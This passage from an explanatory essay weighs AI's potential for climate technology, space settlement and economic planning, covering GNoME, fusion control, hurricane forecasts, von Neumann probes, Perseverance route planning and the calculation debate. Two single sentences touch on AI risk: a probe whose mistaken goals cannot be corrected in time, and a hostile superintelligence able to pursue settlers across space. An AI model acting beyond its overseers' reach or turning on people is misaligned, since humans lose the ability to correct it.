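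The calculation supports Schmidt only if the invention depends on the extra data centres. It also leaves out the emissions from AI-driven growth. A society can also build data centres and require them to use clean power, which is the aim of a voluntary pledge launched at COP31. Technology companies already sign about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power, according to the IEA, though slow grid connections have led some American developers to plan their own gas-fired generators.

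There is room for invention in cutting emissions. Stern and colleagues write that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 depend on technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. By 2023 the IEA had lowered its own estimate to about 35%, partly because batteries and other technologies had reached the market.

### How AI searches for new materials

Better batteries, solar cells and carbon filters need materials with unusual combinations of properties. Chemists can imagine far more crystals than they could ever make, so they first use computers to predict which would be stable. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has lower energy. Otherwise it will tend to break down into that mixture. Density functional theory, the standard way to calculate the energy, approximates the behaviour of the electrons and can take hours for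 a single crystal.

GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023, made the search much faster. It generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicted the energy of each one. Researchers then checked the most promising candidates using density functional theory and trained the network on the results. Over several rounds, the share of selected structures that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that appeared stable compared with known materials, and about 380,000 of these remained stable when compared with one another.

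The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, published its first results on the same day. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays, while software chose the recipes and changed those that failed. The laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Its scientists described the materials as new.

Chemists soon disputed both results. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's stable crystals and found "scant evidence" that any were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained rare radioactive elements that no battery maker would use.

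Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The main problem was that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but similar elements often share positions at random, which is called disorder. Many of the supposedly new, ordered compounds were probably known disordered ones. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, agreed that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

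AI may still be useful for finding materials, but these criticisms show that stability at absolute zero, which the calculations predict, is only the first of many requirements. A battery material must also conduct ions, survive thousands of charges, and be cheap and safe to make in bulk.

The IEA's 2026 report describes an American laboratory where AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than density functional theory, which reduced years of work to a few days. One candidate could cut the lithium in a battery by about 70%, but this is still a laboratory result. Chemists identified the cathode material for the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1980, and Sony started selling the batteries in 1991. Faster screening would leave most of such a delay in place unless AI also sped up testing and manufacturing.

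That may be starting to happen, since investors put almost twice as much venture capital into robots and other physical uses of AI in 2025 as in 2024. Better robots could let laboratories like the A-Lab run many more experiments. But AI-focused energy start-ups have received only 2% of the money raised by all energy start-ups, according to RiEnergia.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could supply clean energy from very small amounts of fuel. The most studied design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that heats hydrogen to over 100 million degrees, turning it into a plasma of charged particles. Magnets must hold the plasma away from the walls, and because it can shift within milliseconds, a control system has to keep adjusting them.

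In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that AI could control the plasma in a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. They trained a neural network in a simulator, rewarding it when it kept the plasma in the right place and shape. The network then controlled a real tokamak in Lausanne, setting the voltage of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas held in the machine at once.

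Two years later, a team led by researchers at Princeton used AI to prevent a common disturbance called a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and the plasma may escape. Their system, tested on a tokamak in San Diego, could predict an instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the plasma's heating and shape to avoid it.

A fusion power station needs steady control of its plasma, but the plasma must also release much more energy than is used to heat it. JET, a tokamak in Britain, set a record in 1997 by producing 16 megawatts of fusion power, but it needed 24 megawatts of heating to do so. A power station would also have to run its magnets and pumps, and it would lose energy when converting heat to electricity.

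Fuel is another difficulty. The easiest fusion reaction uses tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that hardly exists in nature. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kg of tritium a year, more than the few tens of kilograms in the world's civilian stock. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which nobody has done on that scale. Fast neutrons from the reaction also damage the walls, so engineers need to know how well they hold up over years of use.

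AI could design better magnets and walls for fusion reactors, and good simulations might replace some tests. A superintelligence might find a much simpler reactor design. Someone would still have to build the reactor and run it long enough to show that it was reliable, and its electricity would have to compete with solar power, which is already cheap.

### Forecasting hurricanes

AI is already helping people cope with the effects of a warmer climate. Traditional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how air and water move, which takes a supercomputer hours. AI models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, and can produce a forecast in minutes. The hurricane model that Google DeepMind released in 2025 also learned from records of nearly 5,000 tropical storms. For each storm, it generated 50 possible scenarios up to 15 days ahead to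 show how uncertain the forecast was.

DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its five-day forecasts placed the centre of a storm on average 140 km closer to the true position than those of the leading European ensemble model, and were about as accurate as the European model's forecasts for three and a half days ahead. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began seeing its live predictions in June 2025, alongside those of traditional models. In that year's Atlantic season, it predicted storm paths far more accurately than the main American weather model.

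An extra day of warning lets a city start an evacuation earlier or avoid an unnecessary one. This benefit comes from a narrow system and does not require superintelligence. It reached the public quickly because forecasters could compare each prediction with the real storm a few days later and already had a way to issue warnings.

Flood warnings can prevent only some of the damage. Google's Flood Hub forecasts floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries, and Stern and colleagues say this lets people avoid flood damage, which costs about $50 billion a year worldwide. Five days is enough time to move people and some of their belongings, but not to move houses or build a flood wall.

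### What cheaper technology could not change

Invention would help the climate most by making clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels. People would then switch to save money, so governments would have less persuading and organizing to do. This is the best answer to Schmidt's complaint that the world is not organized to meet its goals.

Prices can change behaviour quickly. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's latest *World Energy Outlook* describes an energy shock caused by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz as "turbocharging" the shift to electricity. A large fall in the price of clean power could have a similar effect without the hardship.

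AI companies have the best AI systems and hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, but building still takes them time because they have to wait for grid connections, permits and equipment. Delivery takes two to three years for a transformer and five for a gas turbine, according to *The IEA Weighs in* by currentclimatedp. Technology companies have agreed to buy power from a new generation of small nuclear reactors, but the IEA does not expect the first of them before about 2030. AI can help to design a factory or write a permit application, and robots might speed up construction, but landowners along a new power line could still object to it.

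Carbon removal depends even more on politics. Removing carbon dioxide from the air with machines now costs roughly $600 or more per tonne. If AI helped to bring that down to $100, removing 35 Gt a year would cost $3.5 trillion, or about 3% of the world's economic output. The laws of physics also set a minimum for the energy required. Because carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air, separating a tonne of it takes at least 120 kilowatt-hours. For 35 Gt, that is at least 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, about a seventh of the electricity the world now generates, and real machines use many times the minimum.

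The larger problem is who would pay. A household that buys a solar panel gets electricity in return, but a country that removes a tonne of carbon dioxide shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Each country therefore does better if the others pay, even when all would gain from an agreement.

AI can help governments choose climate policies. In 2024, researchers used machine learning to examine about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which emissions had fallen sharply. Many of the successes combined several measures, such as a carbon tax with subsidies or regulation. A superintelligence could probably design better combinations and predict their effects more accurately, but a government would still need enough support to impose a carbon tax.

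## Space: settlement by self-copying probes, and AI in missions now

Settling space could begin without the broad agreement that climate policy needs, because nobody lives on Mercury or around other stars. It depends more on machines, energy and distance. Altman and Hassabis both expect AI to make settlement possible. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan for how highly automated industry might do it.

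Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no one has seen signs of aliens. If humans could send probes to other galaxies with modest effort, aliens could have done so too, and their absence becomes harder to explain. The plan therefore shows what physics allows but gives little indication of what might happen soon. They assume that people can eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task, and they expect AI and self-copying machines to become available "over the next few millennia". Settlement within decades would depend on superintelligence removing most of that wait.

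### A machine that copies itself

The plan relies on von Neumann probes, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-copying machines. Such a probe would land on an asteroid or planet, gather sunlight and raw material, and use them to copy itself and build anything else in its instructions. The senders would need to deliver only one small machine to each destination.

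Armstrong and Sandberg assume a machine of 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. They reason by analogy with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. But an acorn has soil, water and air to work with, while the machine would have to extract everything from bare rock. As an upper limit they take a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which weighs 500 tonnes and needs 500 years to copy itself. That is about 17 million times heavier than their assumed machine, which shows how uncertain the design is.

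Nobody has built a machine of either size. Theorists have proved that self-copying machines are possible, but *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) notes that building one has turned out to be harder. According to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), self-assembling systems are the only hardware that copies itself so far. A full probe would have to make all its own parts, including computer chips, which on Earth come from huge factories with thousands of suppliers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), however, places large self-copying probes "within immediate human capacities".

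AI could help a good deal with self-copying probes. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* cites earlier reviews that named limited computing power and immature AI as the main obstacles, and AI has improved a lot since 2020. Once a probe arrived, its AI would mainly have to adapt the design to whatever materials it found, and better AI could plausibly supply the engineering judgement this requires. But someone would still have to build the first machine and find out why it failed, probably many times.

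### Taking Mercury apart

Launching the probes takes so much energy that Armstrong and Sandberg propose surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm. The material would come from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Machines would mine the planet and use electromagnetic launchers to send the material into space, where factories would turn it into collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury for more mining.

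Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they catch, that a tenth of this power goes to lifting material, and that half the material is usable. They allow five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days.

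The swarm could grow this quickly because its area would keep doubling. Growing from one square kilometre to the finished area of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres would take roughly 55 doublings (2⁵⁵ is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶), or one every seven months on average. Six years before the end, with ten doublings to go, the swarm would have only a thousandth of its final area.

The size of the first array therefore has little effect on the finish date. If it had the same mass per square metre as the later collectors, it would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, and no spacecraft of any size has yet made a soft landing on Mercury. Starting with a thousandth of that, about four tonnes, would add ten doublings and delay the finish by about six years.

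Energy doesn't limit the speed either. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3, of which 0.3 goes to lifting material. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, that lifts 33 kilograms a second, half of it usable. A collector weighs 3.9 kilograms per square metre, so in under three days the array lifts enough material to copy itself. Most of the delay comes from the five years of processing, and cutting that to one year would more than halve the total time. A superintelligence could make a large difference to processing by designing much faster factories.

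Heat is a harder problem. Lifting all of Mercury's material takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the plan allows nine times as much for processing and losses. Most of the material leaves in the last four years. If only 1% of the processing energy turned into heat at Mercury's surface during those years, the surface would have to reach almost 4,000 °C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to boil iron. Better engineers could do the processing elsewhere, build enormous radiators or work more slowly, but they would still have to get rid of the heat. Even a 100,000-year delay would hardly affect the argument about aliens, though it would matter a great deal to people hoping to see a colony.

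### What the six hours refer to

Armstrong and Sandberg would launch the probes with fixed electromagnetic guns, so that the probes carry fuel only for slowing down. The energy needed to bring a mass *m* to speed *v* is

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light. At 50% of light speed, each kilogram needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 99% it needs 39 times as much, for less than twice the speed. The plan compares several kinds of braking rocket:

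| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

Launching one fusion probe takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, twice what the world now consumes in a year, and launching all of them takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm could supply that in six hours if a third of the Sun's output were available and the launch guns were 50% efficient. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launch would take 11,400 years.

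The authors consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. Slowing 30 grams from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes of fission rocket, and would take more than four times as much if the exhaust were 10% slower. At these speeds, a speck of dust can destroy a probe. For the farthest galaxies, the authors calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to arrive. That number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to hundreds of trillions.

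Even if all of this worked, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would need 8.5 years to reach the nearest star. Reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away, would take any probe at least 2.5 million years. The probes would also have to act without supervision. If people noticed a mistake in a probe's goals one year after launching it at 99% of light speed, a correction sent at light speed would take 99 years to reach it.

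### AI on Mars now

Delays already affect much shorter missions. A signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time. Human planners study the terrain and send the rover a series of waypoints to follow.

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's Claude to plan routes for the Perseverance rover. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and set the waypoints. NASA reports that the rover drove 210 metres along these routes on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

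Before sending the plans, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, for example, ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly than the images Claude had seen, so the drivers divided the route more finely. The engineers expect such help to halve the time it takes to plan a route.

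These two drives make up about 1% of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by October 2026. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), the rover has used its older AutoNav software, which steers around obstacles between waypoints, for over 90% of the distance. People on Earth still choose the waypoints. Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (August 2026) described AI route planning as something NASA was still testing.

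The rover also schedules much of its own work. Since October 2023, software called On Board Planner has adjusted each day's schedule to how long activities actually take, which reduces idle time (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). By December 2025 it had run the rover for more than 700 Martian days and carried out over 12,000 activities (Chien, *Trusted AI on Mars*, 2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10%.

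In July 2026, a Chinese company sent a large AI model into orbit on a satellite to diagnose the satellite's faults, as 李 (2026) reports in *在轨验证“智驾”技术！中科天塔AI大模型随算力试验卫星出征太空*. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans a 2027 mission that would receive no commands from the ground after separating from its rocket, according to Wall (2026) in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

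None of this requires superintelligence, and the gains so far are useful but modest. AI in space is also far from the industry that settlement needs. An experiment aboard Perseverance made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air over about two years.

### Would settlement be a benefit?

Supporters point first to the resources in space. The Sun emits more than 20 trillion times as much power as people use, and nearly all of it misses the Earth. People could use only a tiny fraction of that power on Earth, because the energy they use ends up as heat. Eighty times today's consumption would release heat equal to about 1% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, enough to warm it noticeably. Most of the new wealth, and whoever used it, would therefore have to stay in space.

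Settlement could also help humanity survive a disaster on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation spread over a solar system is far more resilient than one on a single planet, and that spreading to other stars would protect it against a nearby supernova. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) develops a further argument for settlement, that space has room for vastly more lives.

Armstrong and Sandberg also describe some less attractive motives. A civilisation might expand to stop dissidents from escaping, or to claim galaxies before a rival does, even if it has no use for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts races to grab resources in space among the dangers of rapid progress. Doubling makes such a race more likely, because if equipment doubled every seven months, a group with a six-year head start would have about a thousand times as much as its rival.

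The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on other worlds, but its drafters did not have the removal of a planet in mind. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would also block the Earth's sunlight. Its builders could prevent this by leaving open a band of less than 1% of its area, but everyone on Earth would depend on them to do it. Even then, the collectors' waste heat could raise the energy reaching Earth by about two-thirds unless the builders directed it elsewhere.

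As a partial remedy, a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, suggests that humans could try to agree on rules for their descendants while everyone still lives on or near Earth, before distance makes coordination impossible.

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith make a broader case against settling soon in their book *A City on Mars* (2023). Martian soil contains toxic chemicals, the thin air gives little protection from radiation, and nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. A settlement would be a backup only if it could survive without supplies from Earth, which would probably take a very large population. Even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on than Mars. The Weinersmiths also worry that a scramble for territory could lead to war between nuclear powers, and would prefer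 to do the research first and settle later in large numbers.

Advanced AI would address some of these objections better than others. Robots could build shelters before anyone arrived, rotating habitats could imitate Earth's gravity, and automated factories would reduce the number of people a settlement needs. But finding out whether children grow up healthy on Mars would take about twenty years from the first birth, however intelligent the researchers were. A settlement would also offer little safety from a hostile superintelligence, which could cross space too.

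Most people alive now would gain little from the interstellar part of the plan, and none could hear from a probe in another large galaxy. If work on Mercury began today and kept to the 31-year schedule, a probe travelling at half the speed of light could reach the nearest star about 40 years from now, and its first message from there would reach Earth about four years later.

This delay matters less to people who care mainly about future lives, and so does waiting before starting. The expansion of the universe gradually carries galaxies out of reach. Based on the distances in the plan, waiting a year would put roughly one galaxy out of reach, of the 4.1 billion that the fastest probes could otherwise get to. A century spent on research and treaties would lose about a hundred, so there is little reason to hurry unless a disaster on Earth might come first.

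## Could a superintelligence plan an economy?

Supporters hope that a superintelligence would make better use of existing resources by working out how much of everything to produce and who should get it. In a market economy, millions of buyers and sellers make most of these choices separately. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner could do as well. AI has revived this argument, known as the socialist calculation debate.

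### From Mises to the computer

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate by considering a state that owns all the land, factories and machines. Since nobody buys or sells these things, they have no market prices. Planners can count the tonnes of steel and hours of labour that a railway would use, but they cannot add the two together or compare the total with the railway's benefits. Mises concluded that planners could not allocate resources efficiently.

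The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would start with any prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever was left over, and repeat until supply matched demand. Markets adjust prices in much the same way.

In 1945 Friedrich Hayek turned the debate towards knowledge. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local and temporary, such as the fact that a lorry is travelling half empty, and often only the person on the spot has it. Prices let other people benefit from such knowledge without having it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without having to know why.

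Lange returned to the subject in 1967 and wrote that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, but conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

### A plan for two goods

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had shown in 1939 how to treat planning as an optimisation problem. The planner needs a list of quantities to choose, constraints on what is possible, and an objective, which is a number to make as large as possible. Take a workshop that makes only chairs and coats:

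| | One chair | One coat | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (hours) | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Machine time (hours) | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Value to the planner (points) | 5 | 3 | |

If *x* is the number of chairs and *y* the number of coats, the planner has to

maximise 5*x* + 3*y*, subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 and *x* + *y* ≤ 80

The best plan is 20 chairs and 60 coats, which uses all the labour and machine time and is worth 280 points. Making only chairs would give 250 points, and making only coats would give 240.

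The solution also yields prices. With one more hour of labour, the workshop could make 21 chairs and 59 coats, worth 282 points. That is 2 more than before, so an hour of labour is worth 2 points. One more hour of machine time would allow 19 chairs and 62 coats, worth 281, so a machine hour is worth 1 point. Economists call these values shadow prices. A manager who knows them can judge a new product without seeing the whole plan. A stool that takes one hour of labour and two of machine time would use 4 points' worth of resources, so the workshop should make it only if the planner values it at more than 4.

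This answers part of Mises's objection, because the planner has calculated what labour and machines are worth without a market for either. But someone had to supply accurate production figures and decide that a chair was worth 5 points and a coat 3.

### How the cost of computing grows

The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked how long a computer would take to plan a whole economy this way. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considers a problem with *n* quantities to choose and *m* constraints. The best general methods he knew of guarantee a solution after a number of steps proportional to

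(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) · *n*² · log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If the constraints increase in step with the quantities, the cost grows roughly as *n*^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. Shalizi assumes that a desktop computer could plan 12 million quantities in one second, although good software at the time took a few minutes. But a coat in Moscow doesn't help someone who needs one in Smolensk, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take about a thousand years.

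The fastest computer on the public TOP500 ranking, LineShine in Shenzhen, performs 2.198 quintillion operations a second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). If Shalizi's desktop managed 100 billion a second, LineShine is about 22 million times faster and would finish the thousand-year calculation in about 24 minutes.

That estimate assumes LineShine could work at full speed, which is unlikely because large planning problems are hard to divide among its 13.8 million processor cores. On a benchmark that better represents such irregular work, it reached only 1% of that speed, as TOP500 (2026) reports. At that rate, the plan would take 40 hours, or about ten months if the desktop needed three minutes for the original problem instead of one second.

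A more detailed plan that distinguished a million combinations of place and date would have 12 trillion quantities and would still take LineShine 1.4 million years at full speed. A superintelligence might help most by finding better methods. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, and better algorithms contributed more to the speedup than faster machines. Shalizi thinks the best anyone could hope for is a method whose computing time grows in proportion to *n*. With such a method, LineShine could solve even the 12-trillion-quantity problem in a fraction of a second, but nobody has found one.

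### Does everything depend on everything else?

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who supports socialist planning, accepts in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* that the computation needed for this kind of optimisation grows faster than the economy. He answers that real economies are sparse, meaning that each product needs only a few others as direct inputs. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* gives the example of yogurt, which "is not used to produce steel". If there are *n* products with about *k* inputs each, a computer can add up everything a plan requires, to within an error of ε, in roughly *kn* · log(1/ε) steps. With 12 billion products and 100 inputs each, one round of this calculation would take a desktop about 12 seconds.

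Shalizi's *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) replies that Cockshott has solved an easier problem. In the workshop, it is easy to check that 20 chairs and 60 coats need 100 hours of labour and 80 of machine time, but hard to show that this plan beats all the others, especially when each product can be made in several ways. Cockshott's method assumes that someone has already chosen the products and the ways of making them.

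Sparseness still helps, because Shalizi's formula covers the worst case and software that takes advantage of sparseness often does much better. It would also greatly reduce a more recent estimate. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, calculate that a computer performing a quintillion operations a second would need 108,529 years to distribute 373 million products among the world's people and businesses. They assume that having any one product can affect how much a person wants every other, which is reasonable for baseball bats and balls but not for most pairs. If each product affected only 100 others, the same calculation would take about 11 days.

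Some problems remain hard even in a sparse economy. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much empty as full, and an airline cannot run half a flight. There is no efficient general method for optimising with fixed costs like these. But markets do not handle them perfectly either, and a planner would only have to do better than markets. Computation is the obstacle to planning that more intelligence and faster machines are most likely to remove.

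### Knowledge that stays local

A fast computer is little use to a planner who lacks the facts. Supporters of planning argue that Hayek's point about local knowledge is out of date. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, note that firms now record their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which are easy to send to a planner, and that airlines have collected flight information in central booking systems for decades. They also dispute Hayek's tin example, arguing that a manufacturer who sees the price rise needs to know whether the cause is a short strike or an exhausted mine, because a strike may not justify redesigning a product.

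In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could weaken Hayek's case against central planning by turning what local people know into data that others can copy, and by processing far more of that data than any head office could. They model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. As long as only the managers can know their neighbourhoods, it is better for them to own the cafés, because they then gain more from learning what local customers like.

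Once AI can pass that knowledge to headquarters, central ownership becomes more efficient whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could achieve alone. If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership is better whenever coordination raises the return by more than 60%. It may also be better with a smaller increase, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

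The limit on how much headquarters can process also matters. With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, if headquarters could keep track of only ten, coordination would have to multiply returns by about 12 to guarantee that central ownership was better. If AI let headquarters keep track of all 100, a gain of just over 20% would be enough.

Companies began centralising decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This increase fits the model, but cheap imports, mergers and the spread of large suburban stores could also have contributed.

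AI could also move knowledge in the other direction. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that the head office of a restaurant chain also has knowledge, such as about marketing and supply. With AI, an independent restaurant could forecast demand as well as the chain does and might no longer need to belong to one. Goldfarb is also wary of drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of a company. A company can plan internally because it buys and sells at prices set outside it and has profit as a simple objective, but a planner who replaced every market would have neither outside prices nor such a simple objective.

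Some knowledge also does not exist until people make a choice. Someone may not know how much they would pay for a new kind of coat until they see it in a shop, and nobody knows whether a new restaurant will succeed until it opens. AI could predict many such choices from past behaviour, but it would have less relevant data for products unlike any before. A planner could run trials and learn from what people took, but this process would work much like a market.

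Amodei, who expects AI to transform medicine within a decade, is somewhat sceptical that it could solve the calculation problem. He is less confident about economics than about inventing technologies because economies involve many human constraints and are inherently complex. Advanced AI might add to that complexity. If AI also ran the firms, a planner would have to predict the behaviour of systems about as capable as itself.

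### Reasons to mislead the planner

People may also deliberately misreport information a planner needs. If the person in charge of the workshop's machines reports 70 available hours instead of 80, to keep some in reserve for breakdowns, the best plan based on that report is 30 chairs and 40 coats, worth 270 points instead of 280. Soviet factory managers had good reason to do this, because a factory that revealed its full capacity would get a harder target the next year. Shalizi writes that there is "no good mathematical way" to deal with such lies.

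AI could catch many false reports by comparing what a factory says with its electricity use, deliveries and satellite images. It could also infer some facts instead of asking people, as an aid programme in Togo did when it used phone records to estimate who was poor. These methods work better for physical facts, such as how many hours a machine runs, than for preferences. A person who says they badly need a bigger flat may be exaggerating, and satellite images can't confirm how much they need it.

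Better rules can sometimes remove the incentive to lie. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to understate what the object is worth to them. But the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that such rules have limits. In a typical sale, only the seller knows the lowest price they would accept and only the buyer knows the highest they would pay, so both have a reason to bluff. If it is uncertain whether the buyer values the object more than the seller does, no rule can ensure that every worthwhile sale goes ahead without forcing people to take part or using outside money.

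This theorem limits markets as well as planners, and no amount of intelligence can overcome it while people's valuations stay private. It would not apply to a superintelligence that could tell what people wanted without asking them. But such a system would probably have to watch people very closely, and many would think a somewhat better allocation did not justify that.

### Disagreement about the objective

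Even with perfect information, someone must choose what the plan should maximize. If the workshop's planner valued a coat at 6 points instead of 3, the best plan would be 80 coats and no chairs. In an economy with billions of goods, no person could decide the relative value of each one. AI could solve this practical problem by predicting what people would choose, but people would still disagree about what the goods are worth.

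Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must rank three plans, which would spend a surplus on hospitals, on housing or on shorter working hours:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals | Housing | Shorter hours |
| Ben | Housing | Shorter hours | Hospitals |
| Chloe | Shorter hours | Hospitals | Housing |

Two of the three voters prefer hospitals to housing, two prefer housing to shorter hours, and two prefer shorter hours to hospitals. Each option therefore loses to another by majority vote, so majority voting gives the planner no best plan.

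In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a method that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. He wanted it to meet three conditions that seem modest:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
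- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all three, so even a superintelligence could not find one.

Each way around the theorem involves a choice about values. One way is to measure how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. If hospitals would save Ana's life and Ben only slightly prefers housing, it seems reasonable to give Ana's view more weight. The planner must then compare one person's gains with another's, and people disagree about how to do that. AI could show people what each plan would lead to and suggest compromises, and it might persuade them to change their minds. But without a moral assumption, it could not show how much one person's comfort is worth relative to another's.

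Markets avoid part of this difficulty because people do not have to agree on what to buy. Ana can buy a chair while Ben buys a coat. But markets also weigh people's wishes against each other, according to how much money each person can spend, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's hunger. Shalizi therefore argues that markets work better when people have roughly similar amounts to spend. A planner might do better than a very unequal market by most people's standards, even if no standard satisfied everyone.

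People can also dislike a plan they agreed to, because they misjudged what they wanted. A shop learns this when a product doesn't sell. Shalizi thinks a planned economy would need some equally good form of feedback, and he knew of no proposal for one when he wrote in 2012. An AI that regularly talked to every citizen might provide it, though people can exaggerate more easily when talking than when spending money.

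### AI agents that bargain for people

An alternative is to keep markets and give everyone an AI agent that bargains for them. The agent could learn its owner's preferences and compare thousands of offers without reporting anything to a central planner, and people would not have to agree on a single objective.

This approach may also need less computation. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can come close to prices that balance supply and demand, and that the time this takes grows as *n*². Making the economy a thousand times larger would then multiply the time by a million, compared with about 30 billion for a central plan. However, the outcome depends on who happens to trade with whom first, and it may not be the one people would have chosen.

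AI agents could also make deals that are now too much trouble to negotiate. Suppose a factory's noise bothers 1,000 neighbours, each of whom would pay $20 to stop it, and a silencer costs $10,000. The silencer is worth twice its cost to the neighbours, but nobody wants to organise a thousand negotiations, which agents could complete in minutes. Even with better bargaining, though, each agent would have a reason to claim that its owner hardly notices the noise, so that the other neighbours would pay.

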